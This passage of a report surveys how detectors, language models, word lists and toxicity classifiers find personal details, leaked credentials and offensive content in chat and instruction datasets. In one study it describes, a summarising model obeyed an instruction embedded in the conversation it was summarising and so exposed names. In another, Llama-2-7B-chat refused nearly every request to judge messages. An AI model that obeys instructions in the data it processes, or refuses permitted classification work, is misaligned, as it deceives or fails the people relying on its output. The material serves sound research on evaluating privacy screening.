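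### Asking a language model

A checker can also give each record to a language model and ask it to list any personal details. The model can use the meaning of the text as well as its form. In the invented record, it could recognise skye as a person from the words "my sister" and report the chemotherapy and the midwife. With suitable instructions, it could also leave out Sherlock Holmes.

Vats and colleagues found that language models detected far more of the most sensitive types of information, such as health, religion and criminal records, than Presidio did. Recall was 74% for GPT-4.1, 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7% for Presidio. On partial details, such as initials or the last digits of an account number, recall was 78% for GPT-4.1, 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2% for Presidio. The researchers caution that synthetic text may mention religion or illness more plainly than real people do.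 In the maths tutoring test, several of the best language models found about as much personal information as Presidio, with far fewer false alarms.

The main practical drawback of using a language model is that it is slow. Yashwant and colleagues compared their timings with a median of 9.12 seconds for a language model call, about 240 times as long as a Presidio scan in their test. The comparison is rough because they took that figure from records of a separate workload and did not time a language model searching for personal details. Sending unpublished records to an outside company's model also discloses them to that company, although a checker can avoid this by running a model locally.

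Language models also miss names, and they miss some kinds much more often than others. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2026, first posted in 2025), Pham, Kairouz and colleagues collected more than 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. The surname Adomite, for example, resembles the mineral adamite. The researchers removed any name that was also the name of a non-human thing.

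They then used GPT-4o to write two-sentence texts that would make sense with either a person or a thing. One of their examples is about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site, where "the culprit" had probably stayed for a few days. Two people checked the texts, and the researchers kept five for each type of name, which gave about 60,000 test cases. For comparison, they also tested 200 popular American first names. They gave the texts to 12 language models with a prompt from an existing privacy tool, and to two conventional detectors. Some of the recall figures were:

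| | Place-like | Organisation-like | Syndrome-like | Mineral-like | Bacterium-like | All ambiguous names | Popular names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 98% | 65% | 97% | 58% | 93% | 86% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 68% | 87% | 47% | 89% | 81% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 59% | 82% | 12% | 71% | 72% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 67% | 74% | 10% | 49% | 69% | 98.1% |
| Flair, a conventional recogniser | 93% | 83% | 84% | 41% | 81% | 83% | 96.5% |

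In a test on popular names alone, these models would have appeared to miss almost none. The more expensive methods were also not always better, since Flair, a much older kind of system, found more of the ambiguous names than most of the language models did.

If a model labels a person's name as a place, a checker who also removes places will still remove the name. Names that resemble those of minerals were a more serious problem, because the models often left them out of their answers entirely.

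The study used deliberately difficult texts. In a survey, 204 respondents recognised only about two-thirds of a selection of names that the models often got wrong, and they mistook 40% of the non-human names for people's names. The study's figures therefore don't estimate the share of names that a model would miss in ordinary chats.

Newer models have closed much of the gap. In an addendum, Pham and colleagues report that Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash found 92–93% of the ambiguous names with no false alarms. They still missed about one in 13, but the older figures are not the limit of what language models can do.

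A separate part of the study matters more for instruction-tuning datasets because it tested text that contains instructions. Pham and colleagues used prompts from Clio, a system that Anthropic built to summarise conversations with its Claude models without revealing who took part. The data to be summarised were requests to paraphrase the ambiguous texts. In half of the tests, the requests also told the chatbot to keep the name intact even if it looked like a typo. The summarising model sometimes followed this instruction, although it was part of the data. On average, the share of summaries that revealed an ambiguous name rose from 3.92% to 18.20% when the instruction was added, while the rate for popular names stayed at about 7.6%.

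These percentages do not carry over directly, because writing a summary is a different task from listing names. But nearly every record in an instruction-tuning dataset contains an instruction, and many ask a model to preserve, translate or rewrite a text with names in it. A language model that checks such a record for personal information may follow the instruction instead of inspecting it.

### Other languages, misspellings and famous names

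Most of these tests used English, and the detectors often work only for certain countries. R&R's phone detectors cover only the United States and Canada, so they would miss ordinary Turkish, Indian and British numbers in a multilingual collection such as OpenAssistant. Someone checking a dataset can add patterns for other countries, but has to know which countries' formats to expect.

Recognisers have similar gaps. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a free model that marks eight kinds of personal information, had a recall of 62.7% in a small test reported in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026). Its most common misses were addresses outside the English-speaking world. In the 25-language test by Vats and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than the other detectors in every language.

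Patterns easily miss personal information that is misspelled or deliberately disguised. If Rachel Imrie had written her address as "r.imrie at example dot com", an ordinary email pattern would miss it. A phone number with the letter O in place of a zero would also get through. People can write patterns only for the disguises they have thought of.

Vats and colleagues included distorted text of this kind in a group they call "obfuscated" items, and Presidio found only 7% of the group. That figure somewhat overstates the danger, because the group also includes placeholders such as "[NAME]", and missing a placeholder exposes nobody.

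Fictional and famous names cause false positives. Even a name detector that works properly will flag Sherlock Holmes, Shakespeare and every character in a user's short story, so a dataset full of fiction can appear to be full of personal information. Similarly, Elazar and colleagues point out that some of the email addresses and phone numbers that pattern searches find belong to government organisations rather than individuals.

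Using a list of well-known names to delete these flags could remove real people, both famous ones, such as the singer in the FLAN record, and private ones who share a name with a celebrity or a character. Without such a list, a count of 5,000 flagged names may be too high because it includes characters like Sherlock Holmes and too low because it misses names like skye, and readers can't tell from the count alone which error is larger.

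## How well do word lists and classifiers find offensive content?

People almost always recognise a phone number, but they may disagree about whether a sentence is offensive. Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, explain that the harm a text does depends on its context, source, target and reader. They cite a study in which men and political conservatives found hateful material less disturbing than women and liberals did. A word that is an insult from a stranger can be a joke between friends, and a dataset record rarely shows who was speaking.

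The purpose of the text matters too. Kirk and colleagues distinguish "sought" harmful text, which researchers collect to study, from "unsought" harmful text, which turns up in data gathered for another purpose. Instruction-tuning datasets can contain both. Developers may deliberately include abusive requests, along with refusals, to teach a model to turn such requests down.

Two invented records show why offensive content is difficult to search for. In the first, a user writes, "Write a text telling Dana she's a stupid bitch and everyone at work hates her." The training answer is "I won't help insult Dana, but if she has upset you, I can help you write to her about it." In the second, a user asks why so few women in town play chess, and the training answer is that most women prefer hobbies that don't require them to think ahead.

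A word list that includes "bitch" flags the first record and passes the second. Deleting whatever the list flags would remove a good refusal from the dataset and leave the demeaning answer in. Searching only the answers would keep the refusal, and it makes some sense because standard instruction tuning trains the model only on the answers. But the list would still pass the answer about chess, which contains only ordinary words.

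Human readers can also disagree about the first record. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes this problem in ToxicChat, a set of real chats with separate labels for toxicity and jailbreaking (tricking a chatbot into producing harmful content). Combining the two labels into one verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" can cause systematic disagreement, especially when the chatbot refused. A claim that a dataset has no offensive content is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies whether requests count.

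### Word lists

The stock-photo company Shutterstock made one widely used word list, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words", to filter its search suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* acknowledges that the choice of words is subjective and gives the question behind it: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That question is reasonable for search suggestions, where wrongly blocking the word "sex" makes someone type a few more letters, but the same mistake in filtering a dataset can remove a whole document.

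The creators of C4, the web collection described earlier, used this list to remove every page that contained any of its words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that skipped only this filter. The filter had reduced the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. By these figures, the removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. A longer page has more chances to contain a listed word, so using a list this way on a chat dataset would also tend to remove the longest conversations.

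Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The other 69% of documents weren't necessarily harmless, since a page about politics can still be hateful.

The researchers also found that the filter was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of race or ethnicity. In a random sample of 50 documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", they judged 22% and 36% respectively to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of this small sample contained material the filter was meant to catch, but the rest was a substantial loss.

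The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues used a model to estimate the dialect of each document, and found that the list had removed:

- 42% of documents in African American English
- 32% of documents in Hispanic-aligned English
- 6.2% of documents in white-aligned English
- 7.2% of documents in other English

The model was trained on tweets and classified dialect by vocabulary. A slang word on the list could therefore have made it more likely to classify a page as African American English, which would exaggerate the difference. Even so, the difference is very large, and only 0.07% of the documents left in C4 were in that dialect.

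Dodge and colleagues advised against using word lists to filter web text. Lists remove harmless pages and miss hateful and lewd text that contains none of their words. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a later alternative, which blocks 4.6 million web domains and scores page addresses using a list of words weighted by severity. This avoids deleting a medical page for a single word in its text, but it doesn't help with chats, which have no web address to score.

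Shutterstock's list is also no longer maintained, according to *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor that combines many lists. The successor has more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, but its makers say native speakers still need to review it.

Word lists take very little compute to run, and the same list will give the same result on the same text ten years later. Their limits are also easy to see, because anyone can read a list to check what it leaves out. For example, *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of hostility towards chatbots in LMSYS-Chat-1M, uses an English list, so it covers only the 777,453 conversations tagged as English and leaves out more than 222,000 others.

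Much of the damage in C4 came from deleting every match without reading it. Someone with 15,000 records could use the same list to decide which ones to read first. This would prevent the unnecessary deletions, but the list would still miss abuse written in ordinary words.

### Scores and thresholds

A toxicity classifier is a model that learns from human-labeled texts and gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. The user chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags every text that scores above it. For years, researchers most often used Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw.

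Like Presidio's scores, these are not probabilities. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, explain that Jigsaw normalised the scores on data in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose that 70% of the texts scoring 0.7 in such data really are toxic. In a dataset where only 1% of texts are toxic, the odds for a text with that score would be

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.024,

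which is a chance of about 2.3%. The calculation assumes that the toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in the balanced data.

Researchers often choose thresholds case by case and don't report them. For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues ran initial experiments with Detoxify, an open classifier, and set its threshold at only 0.1. Detoxify then flagged 8.12% of user turns. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer, and a high enough one can make almost any dataset look clean.

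Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit not mentioned in its published documentation. Chatbot answers in WildChat average 441 tokens, so Perspective would have left most of a typical answer unscored.

### When tools disagree or change

Two classifiers can flag quite different parts of the same data. Only 3.73% of WildChat's user turns were flagged by both Detoxify and OpenAI's Moderation service, and Moderation flagged fewer than half of the turns that Detoxify flagged.

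This overlap allows a rough estimate of how much both tools missed. If every flag is correct and the two tools' misses are independent, the true share of toxic turns is the product of their two rates divided by the overlap:

8.12% × 6.05% / 3.73% ≈ 13.2%.

Together, the tools flagged 10.46%, so by this estimate they missed about a fifth of the toxic turns. Some flags were probably wrong, which would make the estimate too high. But the two tools probably miss many of the same texts, such as politely worded insults, which would make it too low.

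Which classifier flags more text also depends on who wrote it. In WildChat, Detoxify flagged more user turns than Moderation, but fewer chatbot turns. *ShareChat* (2025) reports a similar reversal in chats from five platforms. Detoxify gave the higher toxicity rate for users on four of the platforms, and Moderation gave the higher rate for chatbots on four.

Newer tools disagree as well. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares three guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether text is safe. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa,

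κ = (p − e) / (1 − e),

where p is the share of texts on which two models agree and e is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard reached 0.604, but Llama Guard reached only 0.340 with the first and 0.301 with the second. Llama Guard's categories come from Meta's usage policy and give a lot of weight to privacy and intellectual property. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from different definitions of unsafe text rather than from mistakes.

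Agreement between classifiers can also mislead. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw, the developer of Perspective, released for public competitions, so the two classifiers share a definition of toxicity. If both pass a text, the second result is weaker evidence that the text is inoffensive than a pass from an independent classifier would be.

A service can also change without its users knowing. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues describe how researchers used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%. Anyone who compared an old dataset's published toxicity rate with a new dataset's rate could have mistaken the update for an improvement in the data.

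Perspective API will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to repeat the Perspective results. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will preserve some old results but can't be used to score new text. They point out that OpenAI offers its moderation model under a name that always refers to the latest version. They recommend open models with clear version numbers, which a later checker can run again.

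Updates can help, of course. Zheng and colleagues built a small test of 110 messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, most of them toxic messages that version 005 of OpenAI's service had missed. They measured performance with the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only when precision and recall are both high. The next version, 006, scored 0.36, so it recovered some of what its predecessor had missed, but GPT-4 scored 0.71. These figures don't show how often either version misses toxic text in general, because the researchers chose messages that version 005 had failed to flag.

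In the same test, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.00 because it refused nearly every request to judge a message. If a script recorded each refusal as "not flagged", the dataset would appear to contain no toxic text.

### Abuse in ordinary words

The answer about chess is an example of implicit abuse, which demeans people without slurs or threats. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services on explicit and implicit hate speech. The table shows the results for Civil Comments, which has long comments with explicit hate, and for the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which focuses on implied stereotypes. "False alarms" is the share of harmless texts that a service flagged.

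| Service | Recall, explicit | False alarms, explicit | Recall, implicit | False alarms, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 91.9% | 7.5% | 74.9% | 12.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 98.2% | 58.4% | 77.6% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft Azure | 71.9% | 20.4% | 58.0% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.4% | 17.1% | 46.6% | 9.0% |
| Perspective API | 79.1% | 3.3% | 45.0% | 21.8% |

All five services found less of the implicit hate. OpenAI's service, which both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M used, missed more than half of it. Google's had the highest recall, but only because it flagged so much text overall. In another dataset, it flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. These tests are from 2024, and the services may have changed since.

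A newer test gives lower figures. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, started with 4,745 hateful posts and created versions that express the same hostility as a reasonable-sounding argument. They then created two vaguer versions of each argument and ran 12 systems on all of them, including older classifiers, general language models and guard models. The share that they flagged was:

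| System | Original posts | Reasonable-sounding arguments | Group named only indirectly | Hostility only hinted at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 57.9% | 27.7% | 70.8% | 42.1% |
| HateRoBERTa | 68.9% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Average of all 12 | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |

Some of these misses are debatable. Three people checked 500 examples of each rewritten version, and at least two of them saw a hostile view in 85% of the plainest and 64% of the vaguest, so even a perfect detector would not have flagged every text. But the average of 21.2% is far below 64%. The main test also contained no harmless texts, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

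The insults in this benchmark are worded more carefully than most people's, so these results don't estimate what a classifier would miss in ordinary chats. They matter more for datasets in which a model wrote the answers, because such models usually produce fluent, reasonable-sounding prose. *HateBench* (2025) reports that detectors have particular trouble with hate speech from newer language models.

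### Dialects and other languages

Classifiers can repeat the word list's mistakes with dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews earlier research in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. The human labels were part of the cause. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

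Changing a classifier's threshold doesn't remove its bias against African American English. *How AI Fails* (2025) finds that one model has a higher false alarm rate on African American English than on standard American English at every threshold except the extremes.

Classifiers also flag text because of its subject, even when it attacks no one. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues found that all the services they tested too often flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that oppose hate speech. An instruction-tuning dataset with many questions about discrimination could therefore appear to contain much more offensive content than it does.

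In languages other than English, missing offensive content is often a bigger danger than flagging too much. Perspective scored one abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Detoxify covers only seven languages, and Chinese, which accounts for about 13% of WildChat's turns, is not one of them.

Guard models have similar problems. *SingGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard model of its own, tests several others on toxic prompts in many languages. Qwen3Guard-8B scored an F1 of 0.84 on one multilingual benchmark but 0.52 on RTP-LX, a harder set of real-world toxic prompts. WildGuard's score fell from 0.77 to 0.55. Several models flagged few prompts in languages other than English, which gave them high precision but very low recall. If a dataset's makers reported only precision, these models would seem to perform well.

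Even these tests leave out many languages. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that many "multilingual" studies still concentrate on English and other widely used languages. There is less evidence for dialects, mixed-language text and languages with little data, though users of public chatbots write in all of these.

### What screening flagged in instruction and chat datasets

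The earlier comparison of six datasets covered only users' requests, but Zhao and colleagues also ran OpenAI's service on the answers, which a model learns to imitate. In Dolly, where the service had flagged no requests, it flagged 0.04% of the answers, or about six. The rate was 0.02% for Alpaca, 0.28% for ShareGPT, 0.45% for OpenAssistant, 4.12% for the sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 5.18% for WildChat. In four of the six datasets, the service flagged a larger share of answers than of requests.

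An average for a whole dataset can also hide differences within it. In April and May 2023, the service flagged a larger share of WildChat's chatbot turns than of its user turns. The rate for chatbot turns fell sharply after June, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an update of OpenAI's models. They trained their own model, WildLlama, only on conversations from before July 16, 2023. The rate in that early portion is probably higher than the 5.18% average for the full dataset, which runs until May 2024.

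OpenAssistant used human moderators as well as software. Kilcher and colleagues used Detoxify to compare 3,422 deleted messages with 71,359 that remained. The deleted messages had higher average scores for obscenity (1.97% versus 0.57%) and sexually explicit content (1.39% versus 0.18%), so the moderators evidently removed worse material on average. But even the deleted messages had low scores, and the researchers conclude that Detoxify alone can't determine which messages are unsuitable. The deleted messages scored low partly because moderators also deleted messages for poor grammar or factual errors, and had to delete every reply to a deleted message.

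The labellers were younger and more often male than the general public. In a survey of contributors with 270 responses, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. This matters because groups of readers can differ on what is offensive, though it doesn't prove that the labellers overlooked anything.

For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues ran OpenAI's service on every message and counted a conversation as unsafe if it flagged at least one. This gave 54,427 conversations, or about 5%. A conversation could belong to several categories:

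| Category | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|
| Sexual | 33,968 |
| Harassment | 21,167 |
| Violence | 9,499 |
| Hate | 3,591 |
| Self-harm | 863 |

They expected the true number to be higher, because they had found many potentially harmful conversations that the service missed.

Zheng and colleagues kept the unsafe conversations for research, including their own. They trained a moderation model on flagged messages and turned 50 attempts to get around models' safeguards into a safety test. Deleting the flagged conversations would have made the dataset more suitable for ordinary instruction tuning but useless for this work.

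Instead, they published the service's verdict on every message, so anyone who wants a cleaner training set can remove the flagged conversations. The verdicts are fixed, so later researchers don't have to deal with changes to the service. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* still relies on them in 2026, partly because a single classifier labelled the conversations with all 25 models. But anything that classifier missed in 2023 is still unlabelled, so it stays in the training set when the flagged conversations are removed.

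## What was found in chat datasets that had already been screened?

WildChat's makers cleaned its conversations with Presidio before release. *Trust No Bot* then checked 5,000 of them with Azure AI Language, a commercial service that recognises more than 20 kinds of personal detail. The service flagged at least one in over 70% of the conversations.

The researchers chose the 5,000 conversations by taking one per internet address, keeping only English, and dropping those with duplicate openings or fewer than 20 characters from the user. The sample therefore represents WildChat's English-speaking users better than the whole dataset, in which a few people wrote a great deal. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, classified the 573,453 English conversations in WildChat's first million and found that 34% asked for fiction. When they counted only one conversation per estimated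 user, the share fell to 7.1%.

### What the 70% counts

Azure mostly flagged names of people and organisations. A company's name is not personal information unless something links it to a person. Azure also mislabelled program code as web addresses ("object.id", for example) and, less often, as organisations.

Like other detectors, Azure flags fictional names. Even a human reader often can't tell whether a character in a romance is invented or is someone the user knows, and *Trust No Bot* describes this as an important challenge for detectors.

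Still, fictional names probably explain only a small part of the 70%. If about 7% of the sampled conversations asked for fiction, as the count by Gupta and colleagues suggests, they would account for seven of the 70 percentage points even if all of them were flagged. The true share could be somewhat larger, because characters also appear in other conversations, such as questions about television shows. It would be much larger in WildChat as a whole, where a third of the English conversations ask for fiction. Organisations and public figures may well account for more of the flags than fictional characters do, but there is no figure for the share of conversations that name a private individual.

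The 70% figure also isn't the share of personal information that Presidio missed. To calculate that share, the researchers would have needed to know how much Presidio had removed, and they saw only what was left. Suppose the sample still contained 100 real email addresses. Presidio's recall would be 99% if it had removed 9,900 others and 50% if it had removed 100, but the cleaned text would contain the same 100 addresses in both cases.

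### What the researchers found by reading

The more useful evidence comes from reading the flagged text, especially in the rarer categories:

| Azure's label | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Email, postal and IP addresses | Almost all correct, many belonging to real people |
| International bank account number | No bank account numbers, but mostly access tokens for online services |
| Passport number | A high error rate, but one real passport number |
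| Web address | Some real addresses, and many fragments of code |

The email addresses are the clearest failure of the original screening, because WildChat's makers meant to remove them and software can usually recognise their format. *Trust No Bot* includes a program file with its author's full name and work email address at the top, which the researchers altered before printing. The researchers say that Presidio often misses details that are not well formatted.

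Azure made so many mistakes with passport numbers, national identity numbers and bank codes that the researchers left those categories out of their counts. This made the counts more accurate, but it also excluded the passport number, one of the most serious finds in the sample. The researchers noticed it only because they had looked at the flagged strings before discarding the category.

None of the strings labeled as bank account numbers were bank account numbers, but they were still worth finding. Most were tokens that let a program use a service such as Telegram, so the researchers kept the category. A script that checked for valid bank account numbers would have discarded them all as false alarms.

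Personal details also appeared in requests that a checker might not think to read first. Azure flagged 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. People who want a translation often paste in a whole letter or certificate, including the names.

### Sensitive text with no name in it

Almost 15% of the conversations touched on a sensitive topic that detectors for personal information do not look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use. The researchers had GPT-4 label each conversation from a list of topics. They then read 20 positive results for each topic and dropped one topic for which fewer than 70% of the labels were correct. On average, 87% of the positive labels for the remaining topics were correct. The researchers did not estimate how many sensitive conversations GPT-4 missed.

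The topics included hobbies and habits (8.7% of the sample), health (4.1%), and politics and religion (0.7%). One request in the hobbies and habits group was for an apology to a friend for stealing his belongings in Minecraft. Another user revealed a habit by asking how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk, but gave no detail that Azure recognised.

The cannabis question on its own exposes nobody, because a reader can't tell who asked it. The risk is greater when a user pastes in private emails or a job application, which puts the sensitive subject and the person's circumstances in one record. *Trust No Bot* found many such messages pasted in word for word, especially about work and money.

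*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) looked for this kind of disclosure in 40,000 turns from two large chat collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and extracted 166 in which users revealed things about themselves. A detector from NVIDIA found no names, email addresses, companies or locations in some of these turns, which confirms that a record can pass a detector and still be about somebody's private life. The 166 turns don't show how common such disclosures are, because the researchers were collecting good examples and removed non-English and sexual ones by hand.

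### A source's phone number

Brigham, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Story*, searched an earlier WildChat release of 650,000 conversations with another detector, a language model that its developer had fine-tuned to mark personal details. They kept the conversations in which it found at least four types of detail and read the remaining turns, about 5,000 in all. This is an easy way to decide what to read, because a phone number, a name, a date and a street in the same conversation are less likely to be a false alarm than any one of them alone.

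They noticed that journalists at two small news organisations had been using the chatbot to write articles. They found more of these conversations by searching the full release for place names connected with the two organisations, and matched 78 conversations in total to 111 published articles. Most of the material the journalists pasted in was harmless, such as press releases, but one conversation included a complete WhatsApp exchange with a source. It gave the source's phone number and details about the source's children, including their health conditions.

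Only the journalist had agreed to the chat's release. Because of the four-type threshold, the search would have missed a conversation with only a name and a diagnosis, so this find is weak evidence of how many similar conversations remained.

### Did WildChat's makers revise the dataset?

WildChat's makers removed the journalists' conversations from the public version after Brigham and colleagues reported them. According to Gupta and colleagues, one of whom had worked on *Trust No Bot*, the makers also responded to that study's findings and "took steps to scrub this additional information".

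It isn't clear how far those steps went. The 5,000 audited conversations were about half a percent of the dataset. If the makers removed only the examples the researchers sent them, similar details would remain in the other 99.5%. If they ran a better detector over everything, they would have removed much more. Gupta and colleagues consider the risks to users sufficiently reduced, but acknowledge that some may remain. On its project page for WildChat, the Allen Institute for AI lists limitations such as toxic conversations and an unrepresentative group of users, but leftover personal information isn't among them.

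Later papers describe the revised data in different ways. *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, which used the most recent version, says that the makers mask personal information that their software detects. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) describes a later release, WildChat-4.8M, as preprocessed to exclude personal information. The first description is more accurate, because detection software can miss some personal information. The second paper is more careful about SWE-Chat, a collection of conversations with coding assistants, and says that its makers filtered out "any detected PII".

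Offensive content is still common too. WildChat includes labels for toxic prompts and also comes in an edition without the toxic conversations. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* reports that annotators came across a great deal of erotic and toxic text in the data.

For the first release there is a count, and it comes with an estimate of recall. A language model labelled 57,724 of the English conversations, or 10%, as containing sexually explicit requests. Gupta and colleagues had also read 300 random conversations themselves, and against their own judgments the model's precision was 84% and its recall 69%. With those two figures, anyone can correct the count:

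57,724 × 0.84 / 0.69 ≈ 70,000.

This is about 12% of the English conversations. The correction is rough, because 300 conversations contain only a few dozen explicit ones. But it gives some idea of how far off the original count was, which almost none of the other audits can do.

### A working cloud key in LMSYS-Chat-1M

The access tokens in WildChat turned up by accident, but Truffle Security, an American company, deliberately searched for credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that give a person or program access to an account. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) covers every public dataset on Hugging Face, the website where most open training data is published. The company scanned 187 million files and found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets.

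LMSYS-Chat-1M contained a key to a Brazilian lending company's Amazon cloud account, which somebody had pasted into a chatbot along with program code. Other people then republished the data, and Truffle Security found about 18 copies of the key. The LMSYS conversations date from April to August 2023, and the key still worked when Truffle Security tested it for its June 2026 report.

Zheng and colleagues don't describe how they tried to remove conversations with personal information, so we can't tell whether they searched for keys and missed this one or didn't search for keys at all. The second seems more likely, because a cloud key is a string of random-looking characters, which a search for names, phone numbers and email addresses would miss.

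The lender's key may not count as personal information, since it belonged to a company. But a lender's systems are likely to hold its customers' financial records, and a key could give access to them, so a dataset can expose people whom none of its records mention. Ayrey reports that another credential in the scan gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information about roughly 300 million people, an estimated 3.7% of the world's population. Ayrey's company has promised a separate report on that credential.

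The lender can cancel the key, which makes every copy useless, but nobody can do that for a name or a diagnosis.

### Why testing a credential gives high precision

Most detectors judge a string by its appearance. Truffle Security also tested whether the credentials worked. For an Amazon key, for example, it asked Amazon's servers which identity the key belonged to. A made-up key in a programming tutorial may look exactly like a real one, but the servers will reject it. A random string has practically no chance of opening an account, so nearly everything that passes the test is a real credential. The main exceptions are decoy keys, which security teams sometimes plant to catch intruders.

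The same test makes the total a lower bound, because it leaves out every credential cancelled before the scan, even if it had been public for years. Of 6,802 logins for MongoDB, a type of database, 6,121 still connected when the company checked. The other 681 may well have been real logins that no longer worked. The scan could also miss a password in an ordinary sentence with no hint of which account it opens, or a key that a user had split across two messages. The number of credentials that the scanner failed to recognise is unknown, so the 221,303 confirmed ones are of almost no use for estimating its recall.

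A working credential can also give access to nothing important. Many of the databases had names such as "test" and "myfirstdatabase", and the median MongoDB database held only 2.8 megabytes. Ayrey says the company checked the sizes of databases and storage accounts but did not read their contents, so it can't say what an intruder would have found with most of the credentials. The total covers datasets of every kind, so it doesn't give a rate for instruction-tuning datasets.

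Truffle Security sells TruffleHog, the scanner it used, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. This probably affected the choice of examples more than the total, because each credential was tested against another company's servers. Outsiders can't check the total, since the report understandably omits the keys. Hugging Face received the findings before publication, and its chief technology officer contributed code to TruffleHog, which suggests that the company took the problem seriously but doesn't independently confirm the total.

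### How much do unscreened chats contain?

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M show only what was left after screening, so measuring how much personal information people put into chats requires unfiltered ones. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters flagged 428,865 of the 1,242,109 user messages, or 34.5%, as containing personal information.

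This count is very broad because the model that sorted messages into categories was prompted to assume that whatever users ask about concerns them, unless they clearly say otherwise. A question about knee pain therefore counts as a disclosure about the user's health, even if the user was writing a school essay. The largest categories were job and education (25.1% of the flagged messages), lifestyle and habits (18.7%) and mental state (11.6%). Personal identifiers made up 2.0% and account credentials 1.9%, so each appeared in about 0.7% of all messages. A publisher who searched a dataset for direct identifiers alone would find a tiny fraction of what the study counted.

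How the study arrived at 34.5% is also somewhat unclear. The study describes using one prompt to pick out messages in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or background, and a second prompt to sort those messages into categories. But age, gender, family, religion and ethnicity together account for only about 11% of the flagged messages. Either the first prompt flagged far more than intended, or the model applied the broader second prompt to every message.

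Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues reported a much lower figure in *Chatbot Confessions* (2026). They collected conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot had shared through public links and that search engines or web archives had stored. They first used regular expressions to replace items such as email addresses with placeholders, then used a language model to look for other private details in the users' messages. The model flagged 8,131 of 100,342 conversations (8.1%).

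The three studies counted different things:

| Study | Text | What it counted | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust No Bot* | WildChat in English, after Presidio | Conversations with any detail that Azure recognised | Over 70% |
| Zaman and Garimella | Donated ChatGPT histories, unfiltered | Messages that might reveal something about the user | 34.5% |
| Mollaeefar and colleagues | Chats shared by public link | Conversations with private details, excluding public figures and well-known places | 8.1% |

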